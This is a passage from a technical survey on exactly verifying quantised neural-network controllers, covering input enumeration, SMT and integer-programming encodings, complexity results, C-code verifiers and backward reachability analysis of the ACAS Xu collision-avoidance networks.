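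Real circuits usually need more than one cycle per result. Kresse and Lampert's designs for a small Artix-7 chip run at 100 MHz and take between 0.2 and 243 microseconds per action. The fastest, for Hopper, computes 4.8 million actions per second and would check 2³² inputs in 15 minutes. The slowest, for HalfCheetah, computes 4,100 per second and would take 12 days. These designs leave out the first step, which rounds the sensor readings, and the last, which converts the result into an action, so a sweep of the circuit alone would miss errors in either step.

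### Simulators and sampled comparisons

When the target is too slow to run the whole grid, a team can run the sweep on a simulator and compare a sample of the outputs with the real device. The result is then exact for the simulator but only statistical for the device. If n randomly chosen inputs all match, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/n of all inputs differ. After a million matches on a grid of 2⁴⁰ points, the two machines could still disagree on about three million points.

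Simulators of matrix hardware show how such a gap can go unnoticed. MMA-Sim matched the GPU on over a million sets of random inputs for each instruction, except in how some invalid results were encoded. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models with GPUs on samples of ten million. But two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers, the inputs to one small sum of products, have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A user later reported a mismatch between Khattak and Mikaitis's software and a GPU. The A100 treats the digits of products differently when every product is smaller than the smallest normal 32-bit number, which almost never happens with ordinary random inputs.

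Tests designed around expected features can also mislead. An earlier study concluded that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra digits when it adds 16-bit products. Khattak and colleagues found that the chip adds each group exactly and rounds once at the end.

If only the order of addition is in doubt, FPRev, the tool behind the NumPy comparison, can recover it without sampling. It fills a sum with ones and replaces two of them with a huge number M and its negative. Any 1 that the code adds to M or −M before they cancel is lost to rounding, so the result is the number of ones added afterwards. For the list M, 1, −M, 1, adding from left to right gives 1, while adding the first pair and the last pair separately gives 0. Repeating the test with M and −M in different places reveals the complete order. A neuron with 50 products and a bias needs at most 1,275 such tests.

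FPRev assumes that the summation order is fixed and does not depend on the values. If two machines have the same order, the team still has to compare their rounding, fused operations and treatment of subnormal numbers. IEEE 754 and the compiler settings determine most of this behaviour on ordinary processors, but on matrix units the team can only establish it by experiment.

The rounding margin is a better way to choose the sample. If a proven error bound applies to both machines, running the device on every point that fails the margin check makes the conclusion about its advisories exact again.

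### Faults, late answers and new builds

Even a complete sweep on the target covers only a device that works correctly. A memory fault can change the weights, so that the network that flies is no longer the one that was checked. Flipping one exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5 can turn it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, and flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit integer weight of 73 turns it into −55. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) injected errors into a neural-network accelerator, with 20,000 runs for each network. With 16 errors per run, about 70 per cent of an object detector's results were wrong in some way, and the system halted in more than 1 per cent of runs. Error-correcting memory and regular checksums of the stored weights address this risk.

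The sweep also doesn't check timing unless the test program measures it. An advisory that arrives too late is a failure even if every bit is right. The longest run time in the sweep is useful evidence of how slow the network can be, but other software on the flight computer can delay it further by competing for memory or processor time.

Recompiling the controller may change its arithmetic, because a new compiler version can fuse operations that the old one kept separate. The verdict applies only to the compiled program that was checked, so the team should store a cryptographic hash of that program with the verdict and repeat the sweep whenever the hash changes.

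Aviation guidance similarly distinguishes the trained model from the one that flies. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the implemented version the inference model. Applicants have to show that converting and optimising the trained model did not harm its properties, assess how the training platform differs from the target, and verify the inference model separately. Drafts of ED-324/ARP6983, a joint process standard of the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, distinguish between an exact and an approximate replica of the trained model. A bit-for-bit comparison over the whole grid would be direct evidence that the replica is exact on those inputs. An 8-bit version of a 32-bit network can only be an approximate replica, so the sweep has to check the specifications again on the 8-bit code.

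## Exact methods that reason about the network instead of running it

Enumeration is infeasible for a network with hundreds of inputs, even at 8 bits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel may change by one grey level, it can take at least two values, so there are at least 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) images to check. Researchers have still verified quantised networks exactly on sets of images like this by writing the network's integer arithmetic as a formula and having a solver search for an input that violates the specification.

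### From a neuron to a formula

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) introduced the first complete method of this kind for networks with several bits per number. Their formula represents every number as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of bits, and each neuron as the operations that integer hardware performs.

Take a neuron with two inputs, which the code stores as integers x₁ and x₂ with a unit of 1/16. The weights are 0.75 and −0.5 and the bias is 0.25, so the stored values are 12, −8 and 4. The neuron computes

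s = 12·x₁ − 8·x₂

t = (s >> 4) + 4

y = min(max(t, 0), 112)

The first line multiplies and adds. The products are in units of 1/256, so the second line shifts the sum right by four bits, which divides it by 16 and rounds down. It then adds the bias. The third line clamps the result between 0 and 112, which represents 7. Quantised networks often cap ReLU in this way.

The complete formula contains these three lines for every neuron, the condition P on the inputs, and the negation of R on the outputs. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then looks for bits that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, the input bits are a counterexample, and if it proves that there are none, the network is safe.

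Suppose this neuron's output must be at least 0.7 whenever the first input is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 0.5625. In stored integers, the solver searches for a violation with x₁ from 16 to 32, x₂ from 0 to 9 and y at most 11. The only solution is x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 9. For that input, s is 120, the shift gives 7 instead of 7.5, and y is 11, which represents 0.6875. The real-valued model's lowest output is 0.71875, so a real-valued verifier would report "safe". Looping over the inputs would find the same failure within 170 runs.

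Giacobbe and colleagues used the solver Boolector, which first runs a quick search that can miss solutions. If that search fails, Boolector replaces every operation with logic gates, making each bit a true-or-false variable, and searches exhaustively.

The order of additions in the formula greatly affected which networks the solver Boolector could check. When the formula added each neuron's products one after another, as the hardware does, Boolector could check only the 6-bit network within 16 hours per problem. When the formula repeatedly split each sum in half, Boolector could also check the 7- to 10-bit networks. Both orders give the same result because the formula has enough bits to prevent overflow. The rearranged formula could be wrong for hardware whose 16-bit sums saturate.

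The verdict is exact only if the formula matches the deployed code. Giacobbe and colleagues say they round towards zero, but they implement the step with a shift, which rounds down. If s is −24, the shift gives −2 and rounding towards zero gives −1, so t is 2 or 3. Running the flight code on a few negative sums is enough to check which way it rounds.

### More bits can make a property fail

A property that holds with 8 bits may not hold with 10. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a small network in which adding bits can break a property. One path through it multiplies the input by 0.5, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies the difference by 1.5. The table shows what happens to an input of 1.5 when the code cuts off digits after each multiplication.

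| Bits after the binary point | After × 0.5 | After subtracting from 1 | After × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| No rounding | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The specification "the output is at least 0.3" holds with one bit, fails with two and holds again with three.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested how often this matters in a trained network by quantising an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons to between 6 and 10 bits. The specification required every image within one or two grey levels of a test image to be classified correctly. They compared the solver's results on 244 images with those of Reluplex, which analyses the real-valued model.

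| Bits | Model safe, quantised network unsafe | Model unsafe, quantised network safe | Images that pass when quantised | Median solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 69.7% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 86.5% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 88.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 91.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 91.4% | 8 h 58 min |

The share of images that pass never falls as the number of bits rises, but some individual images pass at 7 bits and fail at 9 and 10. A proof for one number of bits therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for another, whether higher or lower. At 6 bits, a real-valued verifier would wrongly label a quarter of the images safe.

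In an earlier version of the paper, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) measured how much the outputs differed between every pair of 6- to 10-bit versions of a neural controller that balances an inverted pendulum. Either reducing or increasing the precision could change the controller's behaviour. For a controller with few inputs, a loop can make the same comparison by running both versions on every input.

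The 2020 paper also compares two runs of the same network, which predicts students' maths scores. The solver looked for two students who differ only in gender but whose predicted scores are as far apart as possible. The largest gap was 22 points at 6 bits and 15 at 10 bits, while the average error hardly changed. The features the paper lists, such as parental education and lunch plan, have only a few possible values each, so a loop over all possible students would probably have found the same gaps almost immediately.

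### Smaller formulas and integer programming

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) made the bit-vector formulas easier to solve. Before building the formula, their program computes an interval for each neuron. If the interval lies entirely below 0 or above the cap, the neuron's output is constant and the formula doesn't need its clamp. The program also gives each variable only as many bits as its interval requires, and reuses multiplications, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted by one bit.

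On a 6-bit MNIST network, the improved method cut the median time for solved problems from 2,798 seconds to 5 with the same underlying logic solver. When pixels could change by up to four grey levels, it solved 54 of 97 problems, while the old method solved 1. Most of the gain came from simplifying the clamps. Without that step, the improved method solved 88 problems across all four region sizes instead of 318.

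Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022) replaced the bit-vector solver with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. MILP searches for solutions to linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding is already linear, but the clamp needs a few yes-or-no variables to select one of its branches.

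Rounding needs a trick, because these solvers have no shift operation. For the shift by four bits in the earlier example, let r be the rounded result, which must be a whole number, and require

s/16 − 0.9375 ≤ r ≤ s/16

When s is 120, r has to lie between 6.5625 and 7.5, so it must be 7. The constant 0.9375 is the largest fraction that division by 16 can leave. Any constant that is at least 0.9375 and less than 1 works, because the range then always contains exactly one whole number.

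The solver stores all variables as 64-bit floating-point numbers, whatever format the network uses. Using more bits in the network only widens the bounds on these variables, so the run time stayed fairly stable from 4 to 16 bits. The bit-vector solver timed out on everything above 4 bits in that test.

The drawback is that the solver's own arithmetic rounds. Mistry and colleagues recommend replacing 0.9375 with 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ for B-bit numbers, so that one constant works throughout the network. With 16 bits, this constant is only about 0.0000000002 below 1, but they let the solver accept any value within 0.000000001 of a whole number. If the exact result is 7, the solver could then choose a value just above 6 and treat it as 6. This mistake adds values that the network never computes, so it can cause a false alarm, which running the network would expose, but not a false "safe". Other rounding errors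 in a solver can hide real failures, as in Zombori and colleagues' attack on MIPVerify, which also uses integer programming.

Mistry and colleagues compared their method with a bit-vector method from *An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020). The table gives the number of problems solved within an hour, with the mean time for solved problems in brackets.

| Problems | Integer programming, 1 thread | Integer programming, 8 threads | Bit-vector solver |
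|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on collisions between vehicles | 500 (2.7 s) | 500 (1.6 s) | 500 (25.8 s) |
| 100 on MNIST, ten layers of 10 neurons | 86 (592 s) | 100 (129 s) | 0 |
| 100 on MNIST, two layers of 256 neurons | 92 (451 s) | 100 (162 s) | 0 |
| 180 on ACAS Xu | 140 (89 s) | 160 (17 s) | 175 (230 s) |

Integer programming is about ten times as fast as the bit-vector solver on the vehicle problems and solves MNIST problems that the bit-vector solver cannot. The ACAS Xu results are mixed. Mistry and colleagues report speed-ups of 2.5 times with one thread and 13 times with eight, but each solver's average leaves out the problems on which it timed out, so the bit-vector solver's average includes hard problems that integer programming never finished. They suspect that the integer programming solver got stuck in the wrong part of the search. Running eight differently configured solvers in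 parallel halved the number of timeouts.

They also compared their method with Henzinger and colleagues' improved formulas, using times measured on a different machine. Median times on MNIST were nearly the same, at 5.4 seconds for integer programming and 5 seconds for bit vectors. Integer programming again had the advantage on hard problems. It solved all 800 problems on digits and clothing within three minutes each, while the improved bit-vector method left 288 unsolved.

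For the ACAS Xu problems, enumeration would have been faster than either solver. The networks used 8-bit numbers in steps of 1/16 for all values, including inputs. A distance of 60,760 ft is too large for that format, so Mistry and colleagues must have used rescaled inputs. The public networks rescale each input to a range of width about 1, which leaves about 17 possible values per input and 1.4 million combinations. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's sweep, one core could run them all in under a second, and a simple C loop would take about 16 seconds. The outputs would settle all four properties for that network, including the problems the solvers left open after an hour.

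This grid has a bearing step of 22.5 degrees, which is probably too coarse for a real controller. With a unit of 1/256, the same five inputs have about a trillion combinations, which would take one core almost six days to run. A solver that is insensitive to the number of bits is much more attractive at that resolution.

### What complexity theory says

Verification means checking whether any input satisfies P but violates R. This problem is in the class NP if a proposed input of this kind can be checked in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Verifying the real-valued model of a ReLU network is NP-complete when the constraints on its inputs and outputs are linear.

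This result rules out a method that solves every case in polynomial time only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. It does not establish how long the best method takes.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, and that this helps explain why the tools for verifying quantised networks were so far behind.

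The proof relies on extremely long numbers. Consider the statement "for every a there is a b that differs from a", where a and b are each 0 or 1. The proof turns this statement into a network with 2-bit numbers. One output is always 01, which lists the two possible values of a. Another output copies an input whose first bit is the choice of b when a is 0 and whose second bit is the choice when a is 1. The specification compares the outputs bit by bit. The input 10 differs from 01 in both bits, so the statement is true.

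A statement with 30 "for every" variables needs numbers more than a billion (2³⁰) bits long, but that length can be written in only 31 binary digits. A problem's size is usually measured by the length of its written form, so this problem still counts as small.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) work out when this matters. They distinguish networks whose weights are already in a fixed format from networks that have exact fractions as weights and come with a description of the arithmetic that will run them. The 2021 result is about the second kind.

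| Network | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Already stored in a fixed arithmetic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point arithmetic given with the problem | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point arithmetic given with the problem | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is like NP, but allows exponentially long proofs and checks. If the size of the exponent is fixed, the floating-point case is also PSPACE-complete.

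The proof for networks already in a fixed arithmetic is short. It consists of guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the output. The input is in the same format as the weights, so it cannot be disproportionately long compared with the network. Running the network and checking the output is one iteration of the enumeration loop.

The step from NP to PSPACE requires both richer specifications and numbers that can become very long relative to the description of the problem. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specifications rather than to quantisation, but their own results show that verification against bit-vector specifications remains NP-complete for networks already in a fixed arithmetic.

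A controller that uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers is in the first row of the table, so the PSPACE result does not explain why solvers are slow on it. Henzinger and colleagues also give a more practical reason for the slowness. A real-valued ReLU consists of two straight lines, which suits linear programming, but rounding turns it into a staircase with a very large number of steps.

These hardness results are consistent with enumeration being fast on small controllers. The NP-hardness proof translates a logic puzzle into a network with one input for each true-or-false variable, so harder puzzles need more inputs. If the number and width of a controller's inputs are fixed, the number of runs is also fixed, and enumeration time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

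### Verifiers that read the C code

Software verifiers start from the C source itself, including its floating-point operations, whereas a bit-vector formula describes the arithmetic that its author believes the code performs. Each of the 912 problems in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark by Manino and colleagues, is a self-contained C file. The file declares the inputs as arbitrary numbers, restricts them to P, runs the network and calls an error function if R is false. The verifier must determine whether any input can trigger that call.

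The eight tools had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each problem. On average, they got 11 per cent of the problems right and 3 per cent wrong. The table shows the individual results.

| Tool | Correct | False alarm | False "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
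| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

About half of the problems are safe, so guessing would be right about half of the time, and some of the correct verdicts may be luck. CBMC solved the most problems, but more than a quarter of its "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms. A team can catch these by running the code on the reported input. PeSCo's ten false "safe" verdicts are worse because its output doesn't show that they are wrong.

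The tools did best on small pieces of a network. On average they solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers, which had at most ten inputs, and 25 per cent of those about activation functions. Their average was below 10 per cent for every group of complete networks. The group closest to ACAS Xu contains 296 problems about controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and docking a spacecraft. These controllers have four to eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC gave correct verdicts on 80 of the problems, and the other seven tools solved none.

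Even networks with a single input were too hard for most of the tools. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong verdicts, solved 6 of the 96 problems about networks that approximate a polynomial. Each of these problems covers an interval 0.1 wide. Between 1 and 2, such an interval contains only about 840,000 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a loop could run the network on all of them in seconds.

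Calls to the C mathematics library cause many of the errors, because some tools lack exact models of its functions. Manino and colleagues added the source code of one such library, MUSL, to the 180 problems that call it. This removed nearly all of the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka and barely changed the number of correct ones. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts than before, but most of them were wrong. A ReLU controller avoids this problem.

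The verifiers are large programs and have bugs too. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts on this benchmark because of an error in one of its algorithms, which its developers discovered only when an earlier edition of the benchmark came out. The 2024 version solved 162 problems with no wrong verdicts, the 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong. An enumeration loop can also have bugs, but it is short enough for a person to check line by line.

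### Real-valued verifiers since ReluVal

Jia and Rinard's comparison with ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, probably makes enumeration look better than a comparison with current tools would. According to Manino and colleagues, the most effective current tools bound the output with linear functions, adjusted to make the bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds do not show whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For some properties, such tools can handle networks with more than a million neurons.

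The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives the fairest picture of how fast these methods run. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers run every tool on standard cloud hardware, with settings provided by its developers. Eight teams competed in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test problems, so nobody could tune a tool to those problems.

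These tools prove their results for the real-valued model, not for the code. Manino and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how often the difference matters for ordinary 32-bit networks. They translated two groups of competition problems into C and ran the code on the counterexamples that real-valued verifiers had found. For 206 of the 208 unsafe problems, at least one counterexample also violated the property in C, but for the other two, none did. They had no similar way to check the "safe" verdicts and had to trust them.

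### The four approaches side by side

| | Enumeration | Bit-level solvers | Software verifiers | Real-valued verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is verified | The program in the loop, on every rounded input | A formula for the network's integer arithmetic | The C source code | The network as a function over real numbers |
| Exactness | Exact for that program | Exact if the formula matches the code, the solver finishes and its own rounding does no harm | Exact in principle, but four of the eight tools gave wrong verdicts | Complete tools aim to be exact for the model; the deployed code also needs a rounding margin |
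| What drives run time | The number of possible inputs; network size only proportionally | Network size and the region; for bit-vector solvers also the number of bits | The number of floating-point operations and library calls | The region and the number of neurons that can switch on or off within it |
| Hardware detail captured | Everything in the arithmetic, if the loop runs on the flight computer | Word length, shifts, rounding and clamping, as far as the formula includes them | Number format and order of operations in the source, but not changes by the compiler | None |

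## From single decisions to the safety of the whole system

A network can satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still steer the aircraft into a collision. Each property is open-loop, meaning it covers only a single run of the network. Ruling out a collision requires proving a closed-loop property, which covers how the controller and the physical system (the plant) evolve together, often over a minute or more of advisories. The ACAS Xu problems in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on are still all open-loop.

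Bak and Tran found an encounter that illustrates the difference. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. If neither turned, they would pass more than 4,000 ft apart. After seven seconds the network advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns until the aircraft are 254 ft apart at 61 seconds. Each turn changes the heading by at most 3 degrees, and no single advisory causes the collision.

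Correcting individual advisories does not solve this problem. The override table that Christensen and colleagues add to their networks ensures that they give the original table's advisory at every grid point. If the original table's advisories lead to a collision in some encounter, the corrected network's advisories do too.

Simulating one encounter from every grid point would not be exact either, because rounding affects only the network's input, and the aircraft themselves can be anywhere between grid points. Suppose the grid has steps of 500 ft and the aircraft approach each other at 600 ft/s. Distances of 1,010 and 1,490 ft fall into the same cell, so the network gives the same advisory for both. A second later the distances are 410 and 890 ft, which fall into different cells. The two encounters can then develop differently, so an exact analysis has to follow whole sets of states.

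### Working backwards from a collision

Forward reachability computes where the system can go from every state in which an encounter can begin. Backward reachability starts with the dangerous states and computes which states lead to them. As *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains, the system is safe if it cannot start in any state that leads to a dangerous one.

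Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that backward analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis, partly because the known techniques do not scale well. One difficulty is finding all the inputs for which a network gives a particular output. With rounded inputs this is easy, because a program can run the network on each candidate and check its output.

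Bak and Tran used this to analyse ACAS Xu. Their software rounds the relative position in feet east and north, the ownship's heading and both speeds, then calculates the distance and angles that the network takes as inputs. Rounding these quantities first divides the states into cells with straight sides, whereas a range of distances and bearings is a piece of a ring. They can therefore represent sets of states as polytopes, which are shapes bounded by flat faces.

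The analysis has five steps:

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, is zero. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east at the moment of collision.

2. For each cell, compute the set P of all states one second earlier, given the turn that the ownship was making.

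3. Find every rounded state that overlaps P, and run the network on it. The previous advisory selects the network, so this takes five runs, one for each advisory that could have come before.

4. Keep the rounded states for which the network orders the turn assumed in step 2. No other state can have led to this collision.

5. Repeat from step 2 with the parts of P that remain. If nothing remains, the cell is safe. If a remaining rounded state lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, where encounters begin, the cell is unsafe.

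If the network gives the right advisory on every rounded state that overlaps P, the program passes P on intact instead of splitting it, which keeps the number of sets down. In theory, a path could go back forever without reaching a starting state, but Bak and Tran never observed this.

With steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the unsafe states fill 4 position cells, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed and 240 headings. Each combination has five possible last advisories and two flight modes. In one mode the aircraft stay at the same altitude, so τ is always zero, and in the other τ falls by one second every second. That makes 4 · 11 · 12 · 240 · 5 · 2 = 1,267,200 cells.

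Starting from the collisions keeps the number of position cells small. A forward analysis of the same system would have to start from a ring around the intruder. The ring is about 380,000 ft in circumference and crosses more than 700 position cells of this size.

### One step back, by hand

While the ownship turns at a fixed rate c (in radians per second), its position and velocity obey

ẋ = vₓ,  ẏ = v_y,  v̇ₓ = −c·v_y,  v̇_y = c·vₓ

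where a dot means the rate of change. The intruder obeys the same equations with c = 0. All of these equations are linear, so one matrix A describes the motion of both aircraft, and the state one second earlier is

s(t − 1) = e^(−A) · s(t)

where e^(−A) is a matrix exponential, another fixed matrix. Multiplying a polytope by a matrix gives another polytope, so for this model of motion the step back needs no approximation.

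Suppose the last advisory was "clear of conflict". The intruder flies east at 1,000 ft/s and the ownship flies west at 200 ft/s, so the gap closes by 1,200 ft every second. If the ownship is now 0 to 500 ft east of the intruder, it was 1,200 to 1,700 ft east a second ago. That range overlaps two position cells, 1,000 to 1,500 ft and 1,500 to 2,000 ft.

The program runs the network at the middle of each cell, at 1,250 and 1,750 ft. Suppose the network for one of the possible previous advisories gives clear of conflict at 1,250 ft and strong right at 1,750 ft. The ownship would then have turned at distances above 1,500 ft, which contradicts the assumption that it flew straight. The program therefore keeps only the part from 1,200 to 1,500 ft and takes it back another second.

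The heading step is 1.5 degrees. In one second, a weak turn advisory changes the heading by exactly one step and a strong turn advisory by exactly two, so all the headings in one cell move to the same new cell.

### What the two theorems guarantee

By Bak and Tran's soundness theorem, if the program reports every cell as safe, no encounter in the rounded system ends in a collision. To see why, suppose there were a path from a starting state to a collision. Its last state lies in one of the cells. The state before it lies in P, and the network gave the advisory that led to the collision, so the program keeps that state. The same argument applies to every earlier state, back to the start of the encounter, where the program would have reported "unsafe".

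"Complete" has a different meaning in the completeness theorem than in the definition of a complete verifier. The theorem is about a search that starts with a coarse grid. Whenever the program reports "unsafe", the search takes a starting state from the failing path and simulates the original system from it without rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, the search halves one of the grid steps and tries again. According to the theorem, the search ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system.

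The proof assumes that the original system has a ball of starting states, however small, that all receive the same advisories and end in a collision. Each second of flight multiplies the state by an invertible matrix, so the ball becomes a region with nonzero volume inside the unsafe states. Once the grid is fine enough, a whole cell fits inside that region, and every path the program traces back from that cell starts in the ball. Without such a ball, the search still ends in theory because floating-point numbers have limited resolution, but it could take impractically long.

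The simulation without rounding is also needed to rule out false alarms. Four 500 ft squares cover the unsafe circle, but their outer corners are 707 ft from the intruder, so a path that ends in one of those corners is not a collision.

A "safe" verdict covers only the rounded system, and the original system can have a collision that the rounded one avoids. The verdict also assumes that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. These assumptions favour the controller, and Bak and Tran argue that a collision avoidance system should be safe at least under them.

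The analysis checks for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, the highest in the operating range, two aircraft cross the unsafe circle in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets in a standard way would extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Collisions in the original system and a proof for fast aircraft

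The attempt to prove safety for the entire operating range failed. The program usually found a collision in the rounded system in less than a minute, whatever order it searched the cells in. When Bak and Tran simulated the original networks from the same starting states, the aircraft collided too. The table lists four collisions in the original system, including the one described above.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
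|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 309 ft |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship is clear of the intruder's path, and the network turns it back |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The network keeps advising right turns to the end, and the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when vertical separation runs out |
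| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advice switches from weak left to strong right late in a 159-second encounter |

These failures have different causes. In the first encounter, the ownship is slow, and Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range would let it turn earlier. In the third, the aircraft come only 1.5 ft inside the 500 ft limit. In the last, the advice changes just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran think this jump in the network's input probably caused the collision.

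Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and proved the rounded system safe. The proof used steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, covered 3.7 million cells, and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The slowest cell took 63 seconds. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s the rounded system was unsafe, and they found the collision at 964 ft/s by refining the grid.

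To compare with earlier work, they fixed both speeds at the values used in HorizontalCAS. The program then proved all 38,400 cells safe in 60.6 seconds. If all 128 processors were busy throughout, this backward analysis took about 2.2 processor hours. Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 processor hours, about a hundred times as many, although that system has smaller networks and a shorter range.

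Julian and Kochenderfer's slower method covers some things that the faster proof does not. It analyses the networks without rounding their distance and angle inputs, and it can include sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. They proved a separation of at least 1,046 ft with ideal turns, but the proof failed when they relaxed the model of motion. They also could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because their approximations let the intruder get closer than it really could.

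### What random simulation missed

Simulation is the usual alternative to a proof. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters 100 times in each flight mode, under the same ideal assumptions.

| | Same altitude | Vertical separation running out |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe encounters per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated unsafe encounter | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
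| Fastest ownship in a collision from backward analysis | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In the second mode, an average of 0.07 means about seven unsafe encounters in 150 million. A team that ran only one batch would most likely have seen none. In the unsafe encounters at the same altitude, the slowest intruder flew at 928 ft/s, but backward analysis found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s.

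Julian and colleagues had tested the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, and found a collision risk of about 1 in 10,000. Those results do not separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the controller. Such risk studies typically compare the number of collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well in that comparison and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

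### Exact advisories, modelled aircraft

Only part of the backward analysis runs the controller's code. The rest is calculation with a model of flight.

| Question | How the program answers it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which advisory does the controller give? | It runs the network on the rounded state | The aircraft uses the same rounding, conversion and network code |
| Where were the aircraft a second ago? | It multiplies the polytope by a matrix exponential | The model of motion, and small floating-point errors |
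| Which rounded states does the set overlap? | It solves linear programs | The floating-point solver does not miss an overlap |
| Does the collision also occur without rounding? | It simulates the original system | The model of motion |

Bak and Tran argue that their method avoids the floating-point problems of network verifiers because it only has to execute the networks. That is true of the first row, but in the third row a solver could wrongly decide that a very thin overlap is empty. The program would then drop a state that leads to a collision and might report "safe". The soundness proof assumes exact operations on the sets, so a strict guarantee would also need bounds on these errors.

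Such errors are less likely to affect a reported collision, because the simulation reproduces it without polytopes or linear programs. Both verdicts still depend on the model of motion, because running the controller on every possible input does not show how quickly a real aircraft turns.

Aircraft that turn at a constant rate are an unusually convenient system to analyse. For systems that mix continuous motion and discrete decisions in general, no algorithm can compute the reachable states exactly in every case. Most closed-loop tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe state, but the result is inconclusive otherwise, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes about its own forward method.

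### Forward analysis with one action per cell

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools and 12 problems from an annual competition in closed-loop verification, including a vertical version of the collision avoidance system. The starting sets are often small. In a cruise-control problem, for example, the rear car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s.

These tools usually approximate both the network and the plant, and each error enlarges the other, because a wider range of states gives a wider range of possible actions, which leads to a still wider range of states. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, measured this in a problem with two state variables. The tool Polar's error bound for the network grew from ±0.98 after three steps to ±4.47 after four, while its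 bound for the plant grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

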